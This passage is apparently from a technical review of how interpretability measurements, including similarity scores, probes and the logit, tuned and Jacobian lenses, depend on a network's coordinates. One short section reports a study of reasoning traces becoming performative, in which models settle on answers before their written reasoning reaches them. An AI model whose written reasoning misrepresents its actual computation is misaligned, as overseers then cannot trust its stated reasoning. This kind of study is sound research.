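Even a rotation can change the outcome if the rule for choosing the number of components depends on the axes. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, studies one such rule, column-permutation parallel analysis. This rule shuffles each coordinate's values separately across tokens, which breaks the correlations between coordinates but keeps each coordinate's variance. It then retains the leading components whose variance exceeds what shuffled data usually produce.

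If data vary along a single direction and that direction is a coordinate axis, shuffling leaves the variance unchanged, so the rule retains no components. A rotation can spread the same direction over three coordinates in the proportions 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3. After shuffling, these coordinates have 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9 of the variance. The real component then has more variance than the shuffled ones, and the rule retains it, given at least 40 tokens and a 95% cutoff. Even a LayerNorm model permits this rotation, because the rotation can keep the all-ones direction fixed.

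Karasan tested the effect on five language models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. The measurement used the retained components to decide whether a passage contained the evidence for a given answer. In the median comparison, a rotation that preserved the model's outputs changed the number of retained components for 79% of passages and reversed 26% of the decisions. The median change was 2, against a typical count of 39, so the decisions were sensitive to modest errors. New shuffles without a rotation reversed none of 1,200 decisions, so chance in the shuffling did not explain the reversals.

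Two alternative scores, which Karasan computed only from inner products between tokens, changed by less than 10⁻⁷ and separated the two kinds of passage about as well. Karasan also proves that a better shuffle cannot solve the problem, because a reference procedure cannot remove the correlations if it uses only the data, keeps every coordinate's distribution and rotates along with the data.

### Cosine similarity and nearest neighbours

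Cosine similarity divides the inner product of two vectors by the product of their lengths. After a change of coordinates it becomes

cos(Du, Dv) = uᵀGv / √(uᵀGu · vᵀGv), with G = DᵀD.

Two inputs from the example, (1, 1) in the positive class and (−1, 1) in the negative, have a cosine of 0. The tenfold stretch maps them to (1, 10) and (−1, 10), which have a cosine of 0.98. The perpendicular vectors have become nearly parallel, although the outputs have not changed.

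Cain measured how much the cosine between two hidden states changed in the two image classifiers whose predictions stayed the same after D and its inverse were inserted. The average change was 0.133 for the network trained on Digits, a set of small handwritten numerals, and 0.050 for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

Cain also listed each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change. The overlap, the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on at least one, was about 0.72 for both networks. Two lists of ten with that overlap share about 8.4 entries, so about 16% of neighbours were replaced, not the roughly 28% that Cain infers.

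The distortion grew with the condition number of D, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest. At a ratio of 1, D is orthogonal up to scale and cosines stayed the same. At a ratio of 20, the average change in cosine on CIFAR-10 was about 0.08, the overlap was about 0.63, and 37% of inputs had a different nearest neighbour.

These experiments show that cosine similarity can change while outputs stay the same, but they give less evidence about how often this misleads researchers in practice. Both networks were small, and Cain chose and inserted the transformations, so the numbers reflect those choices rather than the differences that training produces. In an RMSNorm residual stream, the permitted coordinate changes all have a condition number of 1 and preserve cosines. In a LayerNorm stream, researchers should subtract each vector's mean before computing cosines, because the all-ones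 component otherwise affects them.

### Whitening

One way to address coordinate dependence is to convert every network to an agreed coordinate system before measuring anything. Whitening does this by applying D = Σ^(−1/2), which makes the covariance matrix the identity, so the hidden states vary equally in every direction. In Cain's Digits network, the variances along the principal components ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6 before whitening and were all almost exactly 1 afterwards.

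Cain calls whitening a canonical gauge, but it still leaves rotations free. If the covariance is the identity, it remains the identity after any rotation R, so RΣ^(−1/2) whitens the data as well as Σ^(−1/2) does. After whitening, two copies of a network that differed by an invertible matrix will generally still differ by a rotation. Whitening therefore gives cosines and distances definite values, but it does not match the neurons in one copy to those in the other, and a frozen probe can still fail.

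Kornblith and colleagues show that any measurement unchanged by orthogonal maps is also unchanged by all invertible linear maps if it is computed after whitening, which replaces the coordinates with uncorrelated ones of equal variance. The linear discriminant is an example, because it is the difference of class means computed after whitening.

The drawback of whitening is that it enlarges directions in which the hidden states barely vary. In the Digits network, it stretched the weakest direction about 49 times as much as the strongest. If the weak directions contain mostly noise, whitening gives that noise as much weight as the signal. The result also depends on the inputs used to estimate Σ, so two laboratories that whiten the same network on different texts will get different coordinates.

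### Comparing two networks

Given the hidden states of two networks on the same inputs, canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of each network's coordinates such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. An invertible D changes the weights but not the set of available sums, so the correlations stay the same.

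CCA's invariance to invertible linear maps makes it useless when the number of inputs is no greater than the width of the representation. An invertible matrix can map any n linearly independent vectors onto any other n. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure with this invariance therefore gives the same value for every full-rank representation whose width is at least the number of inputs. For example, at a width of 4,096, CCA on 4,000 inputs could not distinguish a trained network's full-rank representation from random vectors. Unrestricted linear probes have the same limitation, since 4,096 weights can fit any labelling of 4,000 linearly independent vectors.

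Two variants of CCA are designed to be more robust to noise. SVCCA first discards the weakest principal components, and which ones it discards depends on the scale of the coordinates. Armenta rescaled the coordinates of real vision networks and reports that SVCCA between the original and the rescaled copy was 0.97 to 0.99, while ordinary CCA gave exactly 1. PWCCA takes a weighted average of the correlations. Armenta lists it as invariant under any invertible map, while Kornblith and colleagues list it as invariant under neither invertible maps in general nor rotations.

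The definition supports Kornblith and colleagues, because the weights use absolute inner products with the individual coordinates. This dependence on coordinates appears only in comparisons with a different network. Comparing a network with its own rescaled copy cannot reveal it, because all the correlations are then 1, and so is any weighted average of them.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities between inputs instead of matching coordinates. Let X and Y hold the hidden states of the two networks, one input per row, after subtracting each column's mean. Linear CKA is

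‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator equals the sum of products of matching entries in XXᵀ and YYᵀ, the tables of inner products between inputs. A rotation does not change these tables, and the denominator cancels uniform scaling. The two networks may have different widths. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA could match corresponding layers in networks trained from different starting weights, where the earlier measures failed.

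*Geometric Stability* (2026) compares CKA with an axis-dependent score that splits the coordinates into two random halves and checks whether both halves give similar distances between inputs. Rotating a representation onto its own principal components left CKA at 1.000 but reduced the split-half score from 0.903 to almost zero. The rotation makes the coordinates uncorrelated, so the two halves have much less in common.

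Representational similarity analysis compares tables of similarities or distances between inputs. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that the function used to compute the entries determines which transformations leave the table unchanged. Cosine similarities are unchanged by orthogonal maps and uniform scaling, while Euclidean distances are unchanged by orthogonal maps and translations. Many studies then compare only the rank order of the entries, which, as *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) explains, also makes the comparison invariant to uniform scaling.

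Some comparisons keep even less information, and Shi and colleagues arrange them by how much they keep. The distances determine CKA, which needs them only up to a common factor. The rank order of the distances determines each input's nearest neighbours. A nonlinear change that preserves this order can therefore lower CKA while every neighbour list stays the same. But invertible matrices can still change the less detailed comparisons. In Cain's experiments they changed the neighbour lists, which are among the least detailed.

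Armenta's rescaling test supports the same conclusion. Eight measures that ignore rotations, uniform scaling, permutations or order-preserving changes of distance all still changed when single coordinates were rescaled. On one architecture, the Procrustes distance, which measures the difference that remains after the best rotation, reached 0.30 of its maximum between two networks with identical outputs.

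According to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), the invariances of a similarity measure implicitly determine the family of readouts it compares. On this view, CCA corresponds to unrestricted linear probes, and CKA to probes penalized for large weights. Someone who plans to monitor a model with a ridge probe, which has this penalty, learns little from a high CCA score if the shared directions have too little variance for the probe to use.

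### Probe families without preferred coordinates

Some nonlinear families of probes also need no preferred coordinates. Lee and Kondor consider families of continuous probes in which a finite number of coefficients describes every member, and in which sums, multiples and affine changes of coordinates always give another member. They prove that the only such families, apart from the one containing only zero, are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Degree 1 gives linear probes with an offset, and degree 2 adds squares and products of coordinates.

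Two examples show why the condition is strict. If a family contains h₁², replacing h₁ with h₁ + h₂ + 1 introduces the product h₁h₂ as well as linear and constant terms, so the family must contain those too. If it contains ReLU(h₁), translations produce ReLU(h₁ + c) for every number c. These functions all bend at different points, so a family with finitely many coefficients cannot contain them all.

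The theorem does not cover small neural networks used as probes, because the sum of two such networks is a larger network. Their first layer can absorb any affine change of coordinates, so in principle they too have no preferred coordinates, but the result of training them can still depend on the coordinates. In the Pythia-70m experiment, the AUROC of a small neural network had a standard deviation of 0.19 across the 20 coordinate systems, compared with 0.004 for a full quadratic probe.

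According to the theorem, a linear change of coordinates doesn't alter the polynomial degree a probe needs for a given task. Lee and Kondor embedded two values a and b, each +1 or −1, in 64 dimensions and trained probes to detect whether they were equal. A linear probe scored 50.1%, about chance, and a quadratic probe scored 100%. No affine change of coordinates can help the linear probe, because whether a and b are equal depends on their product ab.

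Sparse quadratic probes, which use only a few squares and products, depend on the coordinates. Lee and Kondor fitted two probes to a quadratic target in 64 dimensions, one using all 2,145 terms and the other using the 50 terms most correlated with the target. They then applied 20 random affine changes of coordinates in each of five runs, without retraining. When they rewrote the full probe's coefficients for the new coordinates, it reproduced its old scores to within 1.14 × 10⁻¹¹. The sparse probe, with its 50 terms frozen, fell to an R² of −18.3. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the mean, so the sparse probe's squared error was about 19 times that of guessing the mean.

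The comparison favors the full probe, because Lee and Kondor used their knowledge of the transformation to rewrite it but not the sparse probe. A frozen full probe would have failed too. The sparse probe can also be rewritten exactly, but doing so takes more than 50 terms. The test confirms that sparsity depends on the coordinate system, so "50 terms suffice" is not a fact about the information in the hidden states.

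At a width of 5,120, a full quadratic probe has over 13 million coefficients, so probes for wide models need to have fewer parameters. Lee and Kondor limit the number of products of linear scores, such as (v₁·h)(v₂·h). Changing coordinates with an invertible matrix changes v₁ and v₂ but not the number of products. On a synthetic task of predicting a rectangle's area from its embedded sides, a probe with one such product plus a linear part reached an R² of 0.984 with 196 parameters.

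### What invariance discards

A measurement can survive too many changes of coordinates. Kornblith and colleagues argue against similarity measures that stay the same under every invertible linear transformation, because scale can carry information. Gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so stretching a layer changes what the next layer learns, even if the finished network could compensate. They also found that networks trained from different starting weights had similar large principal components. A measure such as CCA gives two networks the same score whether they agree only in their large components or only in their small ones.

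A linear discriminant can reach the same accuracy whether a property has a large or small effect on the hidden state, provided that the signal-to-noise ratio is the same. This is useful for a monitor that only needs to detect the property, but it means that the discriminant's accuracy is not evidence of how prominently the network represents it.

A measurement that is invariant to rotations can also differ between two networks that do the same job equally well. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example with inputs that lie on a circle, such as the orientations of an object. Four neurons have preferred directions 90 degrees apart, and each responds with ReLU(cos α), where α is the angle between the input and its preferred direction. All four preferred directions can be shifted together by any angle φ, and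 a linear readout can still recover the input exactly.

The similarities between inputs nevertheless depend on φ. For example, with four inputs at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and φ = 0, each input activates one neuron, and the inner product between the activations of any two inputs is 0. At φ = 45 degrees, each input activates two neurons at about 0.71. Adjacent inputs share one active neuron, so the inner product between their activations is 0.5. In general, the inner product for adjacent inputs is sin φ · cos φ.

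No invertible matrix maps one code to the other over the whole circle. Each neuron's response has a bend where it reaches zero, and the bends move with φ, so weighted sums of the old responses cannot reproduce the new ones. CCA would therefore also show a difference, given enough inputs. The linear-head theorem does not apply here because it requires an output matrix of full rank, and this readout has only two outputs for four neurons.

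The effect also appeared in trained networks. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 autoencoders on 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. After training, the hidden neurons were arranged around the circle of rotations, with an offset that varied from run to run. CKA between two runs fell steeply as their offsets moved apart (correlation −0.91), but reconstruction error was not clearly related to the offset (correlation 0.03).

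With broadly tuned neurons, the cosine between two inputs depends much less on φ as the number of neurons grows. For n neurons, where n is a multiple of four, the cosine can vary with φ by up to (2/n)·tan(π/n), which is 0.5 for 4 neurons and about 0.025 for 16. Narrower tuning increases the variation again, and training can too. In some runs, noisy gradient descent or a penalty on activity left a layer of 15 neurons with only four distinct preferred directions.

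The codes are equivalent only for tasks that treat all rotations alike, and recognising ordinary photographs is probably not such a task. CKA also changed with the rotation of the input in three pretrained image models, but Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth present this only to show that the effect can occur in such models. When the inputs have this kind of symmetry, a low CKA score is weak evidence that two networks compute different things.

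## Reading intermediate layers with the model's own output matrix

The logit lens needs neither labels nor training, because it reuses the last step of the model's own computation. A researcher records the hidden state h at an intermediate layer, passes it through the model's final normalisation step, and multiplies the result by the output matrix W. A softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

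LogitLens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h)).

Applying the output matrix at every layer gives a series of predictions of the next token. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 with GPT-2, where the predictions moved fairly steadily towards the model's final one.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the logit lens as treating everything that later layers add to the state h as zero. This does little harm if those layers change h only slightly. But the lens also assumes that the layers share coordinates, so that a direction that raises the score of "Paris" at the last layer already stands for "Paris" at the earlier one.

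### The logit lens under a change of coordinates

Suppose a model has two numbers in its hidden state and three tokens, with the output-matrix rows (1, 0) for "Paris", (0, 1) for "London" and (−1, 0) for "Rome". We can ignore normalisation here because it divides all the scores by the same positive number, which doesn't change their order. A middle-layer state of (2, 1) gives the scores 2, 1 and −2, so the lens ranks "Paris" first.

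Suppose we now rotate the coordinates of this one layer by 90 degrees and the next layer undoes the rotation. The model's output stays the same, but the state is now (−1, 2), and the scores are −1, 2 and 1. The lens ranks "London" first and "Paris" last. In general, if we change one layer's coordinates by D, the lens computes W · norm(Dh), and W does not undo D because it belongs to the last layer.

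A standard transformer cannot contain such a rotation, because its skip connections allow only a single rotation Q of the whole stream, with W replaced by WQᵀ. The lens then computes WQᵀ · norm(Qh), which equals W · norm(h), so the rotation does not change the logit lens's output. A network with its own D at one layer computes the same function but has a slightly different architecture.

The algebra therefore shows that correct outputs do not guarantee readable middle layers, but not that the logit lens fails on any particular transformer. Training optimizes a model's final scores, and one model may represent its developing prediction in the last layer's coordinates from early on, while another does so only near the end.

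### Models on which it fails

The lens gave implausible readings on several models released after GPT-2. On GPT-Neo, nostalgebraist tried to improve its readings by running each state through the last transformer layer before applying the output matrix. Even so, Belrose and colleagues show an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B in which readable predictions appear only from layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

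On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens also favoured certain tokens regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over many texts and compared them with the model's own averages using KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. The divergence was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits.

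All these models are attention-based transformers, as GPT-2 is, so the kind of layer does not explain why the lens works on one and fails on another. Zhao (2026), in *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals*, nevertheless suggests that the kind of layer matters. Zhao compared two small models:

- Qwen3-0.6B uses attention in all 28 layers.
- Qwen3.5-0.8B is a hybrid. It uses standard attention in 6 of its 24 layers and Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, in the other 18.

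Zhao applied the output matrix to a middle layer and recorded the rank of a few tokens from a written persona description, such as "speak concisely". The rank was 6,020 on the attention model and 147,511 on the hybrid. Zhao concludes that the rank is noise on the hybrid and that researchers must choose a readout to suit the architecture.

These ranks mean little without the vocabulary sizes, which Zhao does not give. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) gives 248,320 tokens for Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger hybrid, and *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) gives about 152,000 for Qwen3-8B. If the small models share these vocabularies, the target tokens were 4% of the way down the attention model's list and 59% of the way down the hybrid's. Random scores would put them at 50% on average, so the hybrid's reading is close to chance. Zhao calls the hybrid's rank of 147,511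 close to the vocabulary size, which would be true if the vocabulary had 152,000 tokens. That rank would then be 97% of the way down the list, which would not be noise, because random scores do not push a token to the bottom.

The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of attention. The two models differ in size and generation, as Zhao acknowledges. The target tokens may differ too, because Zhao selected them partly from the final layer's top-ranked tokens. Zhao does not say whether the hidden states passed through the final normalisation step, whose learned scale weights can change the ranking.

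Results from other models make it unlikely that the logit lens fails in general on architectures other than pure attention. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) measured how often the lens's top token was the right answer to prompts such as "Paris is the capital of". On Gemma-2-2B, an attention model with 26 layers, the top token was never right at layers 0 to 15, and accuracy rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Three other attention models had no correct answers in the first 70 to 80% of their depth. Mamba-1.4B and RWKV-1.6B, which do not use standard attention, showed the same pattern. A failed readout halfway through a hybrid model may therefore be normal for that depth, although Billa's test is stricter than Zhao's because it counts only the top token.

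Very poor ranks also occur in pure-attention models. Garcia asked Qwen3-8B to count items in a short passage. Linear probes recovered the count with an R² above 0.99, yet at the last layer the median rank of the correct digit was about 55,000. The directions that encoded the count were nearly perpendicular to the digits' rows in the output matrix, with cosines of at most 0.032, so the model did not turn the count into an answer. A coordinate mismatch cannot explain this failure, because the output matrix is meant to be applied to the last layer.

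Zhao recommends replacing the rank with the cosine between the hidden state and a token's row in the output matrix W, and reports that this works on both models. The cosine still assumes that the two layers share coordinates, because it compares a middle-layer state with a last-layer direction. Unlike the rank, it also changes when the same vector is added to every row of W, even though the model's probabilities stay the same.

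The evidence for the cosine is also weaker than it looks. The baseline values were only 0.0021 and 0.0031, so the states were almost perpendicular to the target directions. The cosine rose when Zhao added a persona vector to the hybrid's middle layer, but Zhao calculates that the addition itself accounts for 123% of the rise at that layer, so the model's processing slightly reduced the rise. From five layers later onwards, the model's processing produced the whole rise, so those readings are better evidence.

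### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues trace the logit lens's failures to two causes. First, the lens leaves out the vectors that later layers add, and if their average is far from zero, this shifts every reading by a constant amount. Second, the coordinates drift with depth. In Pythia 12B, two coordinates with very large variance appear at layer 4. Apart from such outliers, the covariance matrices of two layers become less alike the further apart the layers are, and the last layer often differs sharply from those before it.

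The tuned lens corrects for both causes by fitting a matrix A and an offset b for each layer:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b).

Belrose and colleagues keep the model fixed and train A and b to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final probabilities. Because the target is the model's output and not the correct next token, training does not push the lens to learn facts that the model has not learned. A starts as the identity matrix, and training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. An alternative is to train a new output matrix for each layer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, each of these matrices would have about twelve times as many entries as A. Belrose and colleagues found that such matrices took longer to train and often predicted worse.

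On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens and was much less biased towards particular tokens. Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the model used the same features as the lens. They found the directions in the hidden state that most affected the lens's reading and removed them from the model's computation. Removing them tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output.

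If the hidden state changes to h′ = Dh, a tuned lens with its old weights cannot give the old readings. Refitting the lens can restore them exactly, because the matrix A′ = AD⁻¹ gives A′h′ + b = Ah + b. However, Belrose and colleagues use weight decay and a short training run, which may prevent an exact match even after refitting, as with linear probes.

Belrose and colleagues tested how well a lens transfers by applying the lens for one layer of Pythia 12B to its other layers. The loss increased more when the layers' covariance matrices were less similar (rank correlation −0.78), and only slightly between nearby layers. They also applied a lens fitted to LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by further training LLaMA. They used Vicuna's own output matrix but kept the old A and b. The error was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than with a lens fitted to Vicuna on general text, and not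 significantly different on chat data. The further training had apparently left most of the coordinates unchanged, but this is little evidence about models trained separately.

Billa found that a tuned lens raised accuracy on geography prompts at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B from 26% to 70%. Across the models tested, the tuned lens produced correct answers two to five layers earlier than the logit lens. A small neural network placed before the output matrix produced some correct answers much earlier still, so Billa infers that the middle layers encode them nonlinearly.

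That inference is uncertain because Billa trained the neural network on labelled examples of the task, while the tuned lens learned only to imitate the model's output on general text. On geography, the neural network reached 100% accuracy, although the model answered only 60% of the prompts correctly. The neural network must have learned some of the answers from its training data or found information that the model does not use.

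Billa also reports that the logit lens's accuracy on geography fell to 0.2% at the last layer of a Qwen model, and that the tuned lens raised it to 58%. Billa attributes the fall to a mismatch in the normalisation step. But at the true last layer, the logit lens is the model's own output calculation, so it should be exactly as accurate as the model. More likely, the recorded state was not the one the model normalises. For instance, if the software saved the last state after normalisation, the researcher would have normalised it twice. The tuned lens would then have corrected a recording error rather than a difference between layers.

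### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens estimates how each layer's coordinates relate to those of the last layer by measuring the effect of small changes. Mazaheri, who credits the method to Gurnee and colleagues (2026), defines it through the matrix

J = E[∂h_final / ∂h].

The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of the final state changes when coordinate j of h changes slightly. E means an average over many inputs. The lens then reads

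JacobianLens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh)).

Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REVEAL*, use the same formula with matrices that others had already computed.

The final state is h + F(h), where F(h) is everything the later layers add, so J is the identity plus the average derivative of F. If that average is zero, J is the identity and the Jacobian lens becomes the logit lens. The Jacobian lens can therefore account for later layers that turn one direction into another, which the logit lens ignores.

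Its behaviour under a change of coordinates follows from the chain rule. Let g be the function that the later layers apply, so that h_final = g(h). In the new network, h′ = Dh, and the later layers must compute g(D⁻¹h′) to reach the same final state. Differentiating with respect to h′ gives the old derivative multiplied by D⁻¹. Because D is the same for every input, it can move outside the average, so

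J′ = JD⁻¹ and J′h′ = JD⁻¹Dh = Jh.

In the three-token example, suppose the later layers of the original network add nothing, so J is the identity. After the rotation, J′ is the reverse rotation, which turns (−1, 2) back into (2, 1), so the lens ranks "Paris" first again.

This invariance requires recomputing J on the new network, because the old matrix would give JDh. It holds for linear changes of coordinates but not for shifts. If a layer's state becomes h + c and the next layer subtracts c, J stays the same, so the lens gives J(h + c) instead of Jh. A refitted tuned lens can absorb c into its offset.

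The next table compares the three lenses, assuming that each uses the new network's own output matrix. "After refitting" means fitting the tuned lens from scratch, without a penalty, until it reaches the best fit.

| Change of coordinates | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rotation of the whole residual stream | Same reading | Same after refitting | Same after recomputing J |
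| One layer multiplied by a positive number | Same reading | Same after refitting | Same, even with the old J |
| An invertible matrix at one intermediate layer | Reading changes | Same after refitting | Same after recomputing J |
| A fixed vector added at one intermediate layer | Reading changes | Same after refitting | Reading changes |

A gauge-free reading may still be inaccurate, because J is an average slope, while the real effect of a change in h varies between inputs and need not be proportional to the size of the change. Two networks that differ only by D will give identical Jacobian readings, but those readings may predict the networks' outputs poorly.

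### Rescaling by depth

Researchers can also study J itself, for example by comparing its size across layers to see which ones affect the output most. Mazaheri shows that equal outputs do not determine that size. For any positive numbers a, one per layer, there is a network with the same outputs in which the hidden state at each layer is a times its old value. Normalisation discards the overall scale, so each layer computes what it did before. The network then only has to scale what the layer adds, and the running total, to match. The Jacobian at layer ℓ becomes

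J′ = (a_last / a_ℓ) · J.

We therefore can't draw conclusions from any number computed from J alone that changes when J is multiplied by a constant, such as the trace, the average diagonal entry, the largest singular value or the overall norm. By choosing the factor for each layer, we could give a plot of the norm against depth any shape. Rescaling doesn't change ratios such as the largest singular value divided by the smallest, but a general D can, while the rank of J stays the same under both.

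Mazaheri tested the argument on Qwen3.5-9B by doubling the hidden states from layer 20 upwards. The model's scores changed by at most 0.000014 and the lens readings by at most 0.000004. The average diagonal entry of J doubled at layer 19 and stayed the same at layer 20, as the formula predicts. The test needed 32-bit arithmetic because rounding in a common 16-bit format caused a drift of about 3%, enough to hide the exact equality.

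The factors must differ between layers, since a common factor cancels in the formula. A plain skip connection has no place for such a factor, so the rescaled network has a slightly different architecture, as Mazaheri acknowledges. Within one standard transformer, the architecture arguably fixes the relative scale of the layers, but this does not help when comparing architectures that scale their skip connections differently.

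The Jacobian lens's reading survives this rescaling even with the old matrix, because J(ah) = a · Jh and the final normalisation removes a. A tuned lens must be refitted, because its offset does not grow with h:

A(ah) + b = a · (Ah + b/a).

If we multiply the hidden state by a before adding the offset, normalisation removes the overall factor of a but leaves the offset with only 1/a of its former influence. Doubling the hidden state therefore halves the offset's influence, which can change how the tokens are ranked.

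### Two scores from the same lens

Even a gauge-free lens can give misleading results, depending on the scale a researcher uses to report them. Mazaheri's main experiment used Qwen3.6-27B, a 64-layer hybrid. Each prompt contained a table that assigned symbols to four languages, followed by a passage in one of them. Some prompts asked for the symbol of the passage's language, and control prompts asked whether the passage contained a question mark. The model answered 94% of both kinds correctly. Mazaheri then used the Jacobian lens to test whether the language's name ranked higher when the model had to identify the language.

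Let n be the number of tokens that score higher than the language's name, and V the size of the vocabulary. Mazaheri calculated two scores from the same ranking:

- the percentile score, 1 − n/(V − 1)
- the logarithmic score, −log₁₀(1 + n)

In a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, a rise from 25th place to first raises the percentile score by only 0.0001 but the logarithmic score by 1.4. A rise from about 100,000th place to 50,000th raises the percentile score by 0.2 and the logarithmic score by 0.3. The percentile score therefore mostly reflects movement among tokens that the model is very unlikely to produce. At layers 40 to 44, the percentile score was above 0.999 in 92% of the readings for prompts that required the language, which left it almost no room to increase.

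The difference between the two kinds of prompt peaked at layer 26 on the percentile score but at layer 41 on the logarithmic score, and the two depth profiles had a correlation of only 0.581. On the logarithmic score, the difference was 3.50 at layer 41, about a 3,200-fold improvement in rank, and 1.22 at layer 26, about a 17-fold improvement.

An experiment that did not use the lens supports the later peak. Mazaheri replaced hidden states at the end of a prompt with those from a prompt about another language, and checked whether the model switched to the other language's symbol. Replacements up to layer 33 did not detectably cause this switch, but those at layers 39 to 45 clearly did.

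The choice of score also affects comparisons between models. In four models, Mazaheri compared prompts that required the model to work out the language with prompts that told it which language to use. The language's name ranked higher in the first kind on both scores, but the order of the models was exactly reversed:

| Model | Rise in percentile score | Rise in logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31B | 0.086 | 0.17 |
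| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.050 | 1.31 |
| phi-4 | 0.043 | 1.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.035 | 1.54 |

The two columns lead to contradictory conclusions about which model responds most, even though all four models used the same kind of lens and both scores came from the same rankings. A reader who saw only one column could be confident in its result without knowing that the other contradicts it.

Du and colleagues use a percentile score, averaged over the tokens of a recorded response, to match similar moments in successful and failed runs of AI agents. If most tokens rank near the top, the few that rank badly largely determine the average. A response whose tokens all rank first would score almost the same as one whose tokens all rank 25th.

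For tasks with two possible answers, a researcher can avoid ranks. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compute the log-odds between the answers as norm(h) · v, where v is the difference between their rows in the output matrix W. This score has no ceiling and does not depend on how the rest of the vocabulary ranks. Adding the same vector to every row of W does not change the score, because the addition cancels in v. At an intermediate layer, the score relies on the same assumption about coordinates as any other use of the logit lens, although Chlenski and colleagues call it a valid estimate at any depth.

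Tokenization can also make rankings incomparable. Mazaheri notes that many models have separate tokens for "Spanish" with and without a leading space. On one model, scoring the wrong form reduced successes from 10 in 36 to none. Mazaheri excluded Mistral-Small-3.2-24B because it does not make this distinction and only 7 of the 20 language names are single tokens in its vocabulary.

A large change in a lens reading does not always mean a large effect on the model's behaviour. At layer 39 of Qwen3.6-27B, Mazaheri replaced the whole hidden state, the output of the attention layer, or the output of one attention head with values from a prompt about another language. All three moved the lens reading towards the other language by similar amounts (1.63 to 1.83 on the logarithmic score), but their effects on the model's preference for the corresponding answer differed by a factor of 7.4. Replacing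 the hidden state made the model choose that answer in 29 of 80 cases, while replacing the attention output did so in one case and replacing the single head's output in none.

### When the choice of lens matters

On some tasks, the logit lens and the tuned lens give nearly the same results. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models settle on an answer before their written reasoning reaches it. After each step of the reasoning, they used the logit lens to estimate the probability of the correct answer and counted the model as committed if that probability exceeded 0.3. In four combinations of model and benchmark, the tuned lens gave the same yes-or-no classification at least 99.2% of the time.

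This is good evidence that the tuned lens would not have changed their conclusions in those four cases, but weaker evidence that the two lenses measure the same thing. A threshold hides differences between, say, probabilities of 0.4 and 0.9. Agreement can also be high because one answer is rare. If each lens gave a positive result on a random 1% of steps, independently of the other, they would still agree about 98% of the time.

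The logit lens may even be better than the tuned lens for choosing where to intervene in a model. In steering, a researcher adds a vector to the hidden state to push the model towards a particular answer. Billa tried this at every layer of Gemma-2-2B with five kinds of prompt and compared the layer where steering worked best with the layer where each lens was most accurate. For four kinds of prompt, steering at the logit lens's most accurate layer achieved at least 99.7% of the best possible effect. Steering at the tuned lens's most accurate layer achieved 88%, 47%, 8% and −2%. The tuned lens did better only on geography, where its most accurate layer was the best one for steering and the logit lens's most accurate layer gave almost no effect.

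Billa's explanation is that the model applies its own output matrix to the added vector, without the tuned lens's correction. A direction already in the last layer's coordinates can affect the output directly, while one that needs a correction depends on later layers to supply it. The logit lens's dependence on coordinates is therefore useful information when choosing a vector to add. The comparison covers five kinds of prompt on one model, so the advantage may not hold for other prompts or models.

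Li and colleagues also compared the logit lens with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into a separate run of the model, which then generates text describing the state's content. The two methods agreed on 75.6% of steps at middle depth and 74.7% at the final layer. Only the logit lens detected the answer in 0.0% and 1.5% of steps, respectively, so in nearly all the disagreements only Patchscopes detected it.

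At middle depth, such a gap could mean that the answer is present in coordinates the output matrix cannot read, but this does not explain the gap at the final layer, which was almost as large. Patchscopes gives the model further layers of computation, so the model may work out answers that the hidden state only implies. The two methods may also have different thresholds for counting an answer as found.

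## Reading a network in the coordinates of its task

When a network has learned a well-understood task, such as modular arithmetic, a researcher may be able to use the task's mathematics to find coordinates in which the answer follows from a simple rule. The researcher can then look for that rule in the hidden states without fitting any weights, but must guess which mathematical description suits the task and whether the network has learned a solution of that form.

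### Addition as rotation

Addition modulo p works like a clock with p hours, where 0 follows p − 1. We can place each number n on a circle, at the point

(cos(2πkn/p), sin(2πkn/p)).

The frequency k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle. Adding m to n turns the point by an angle of 2πkm/p. With p = 7 and k = 1, each step is about 51 degrees, so 3 + 5 is eight steps, or one full turn plus one step, which gives 1.

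If the hidden state contains the point for a + b, a linear output layer can finish the calculation. It multiplies the two coordinates by the cosine and sine for each candidate answer c and adds the results, which gives the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

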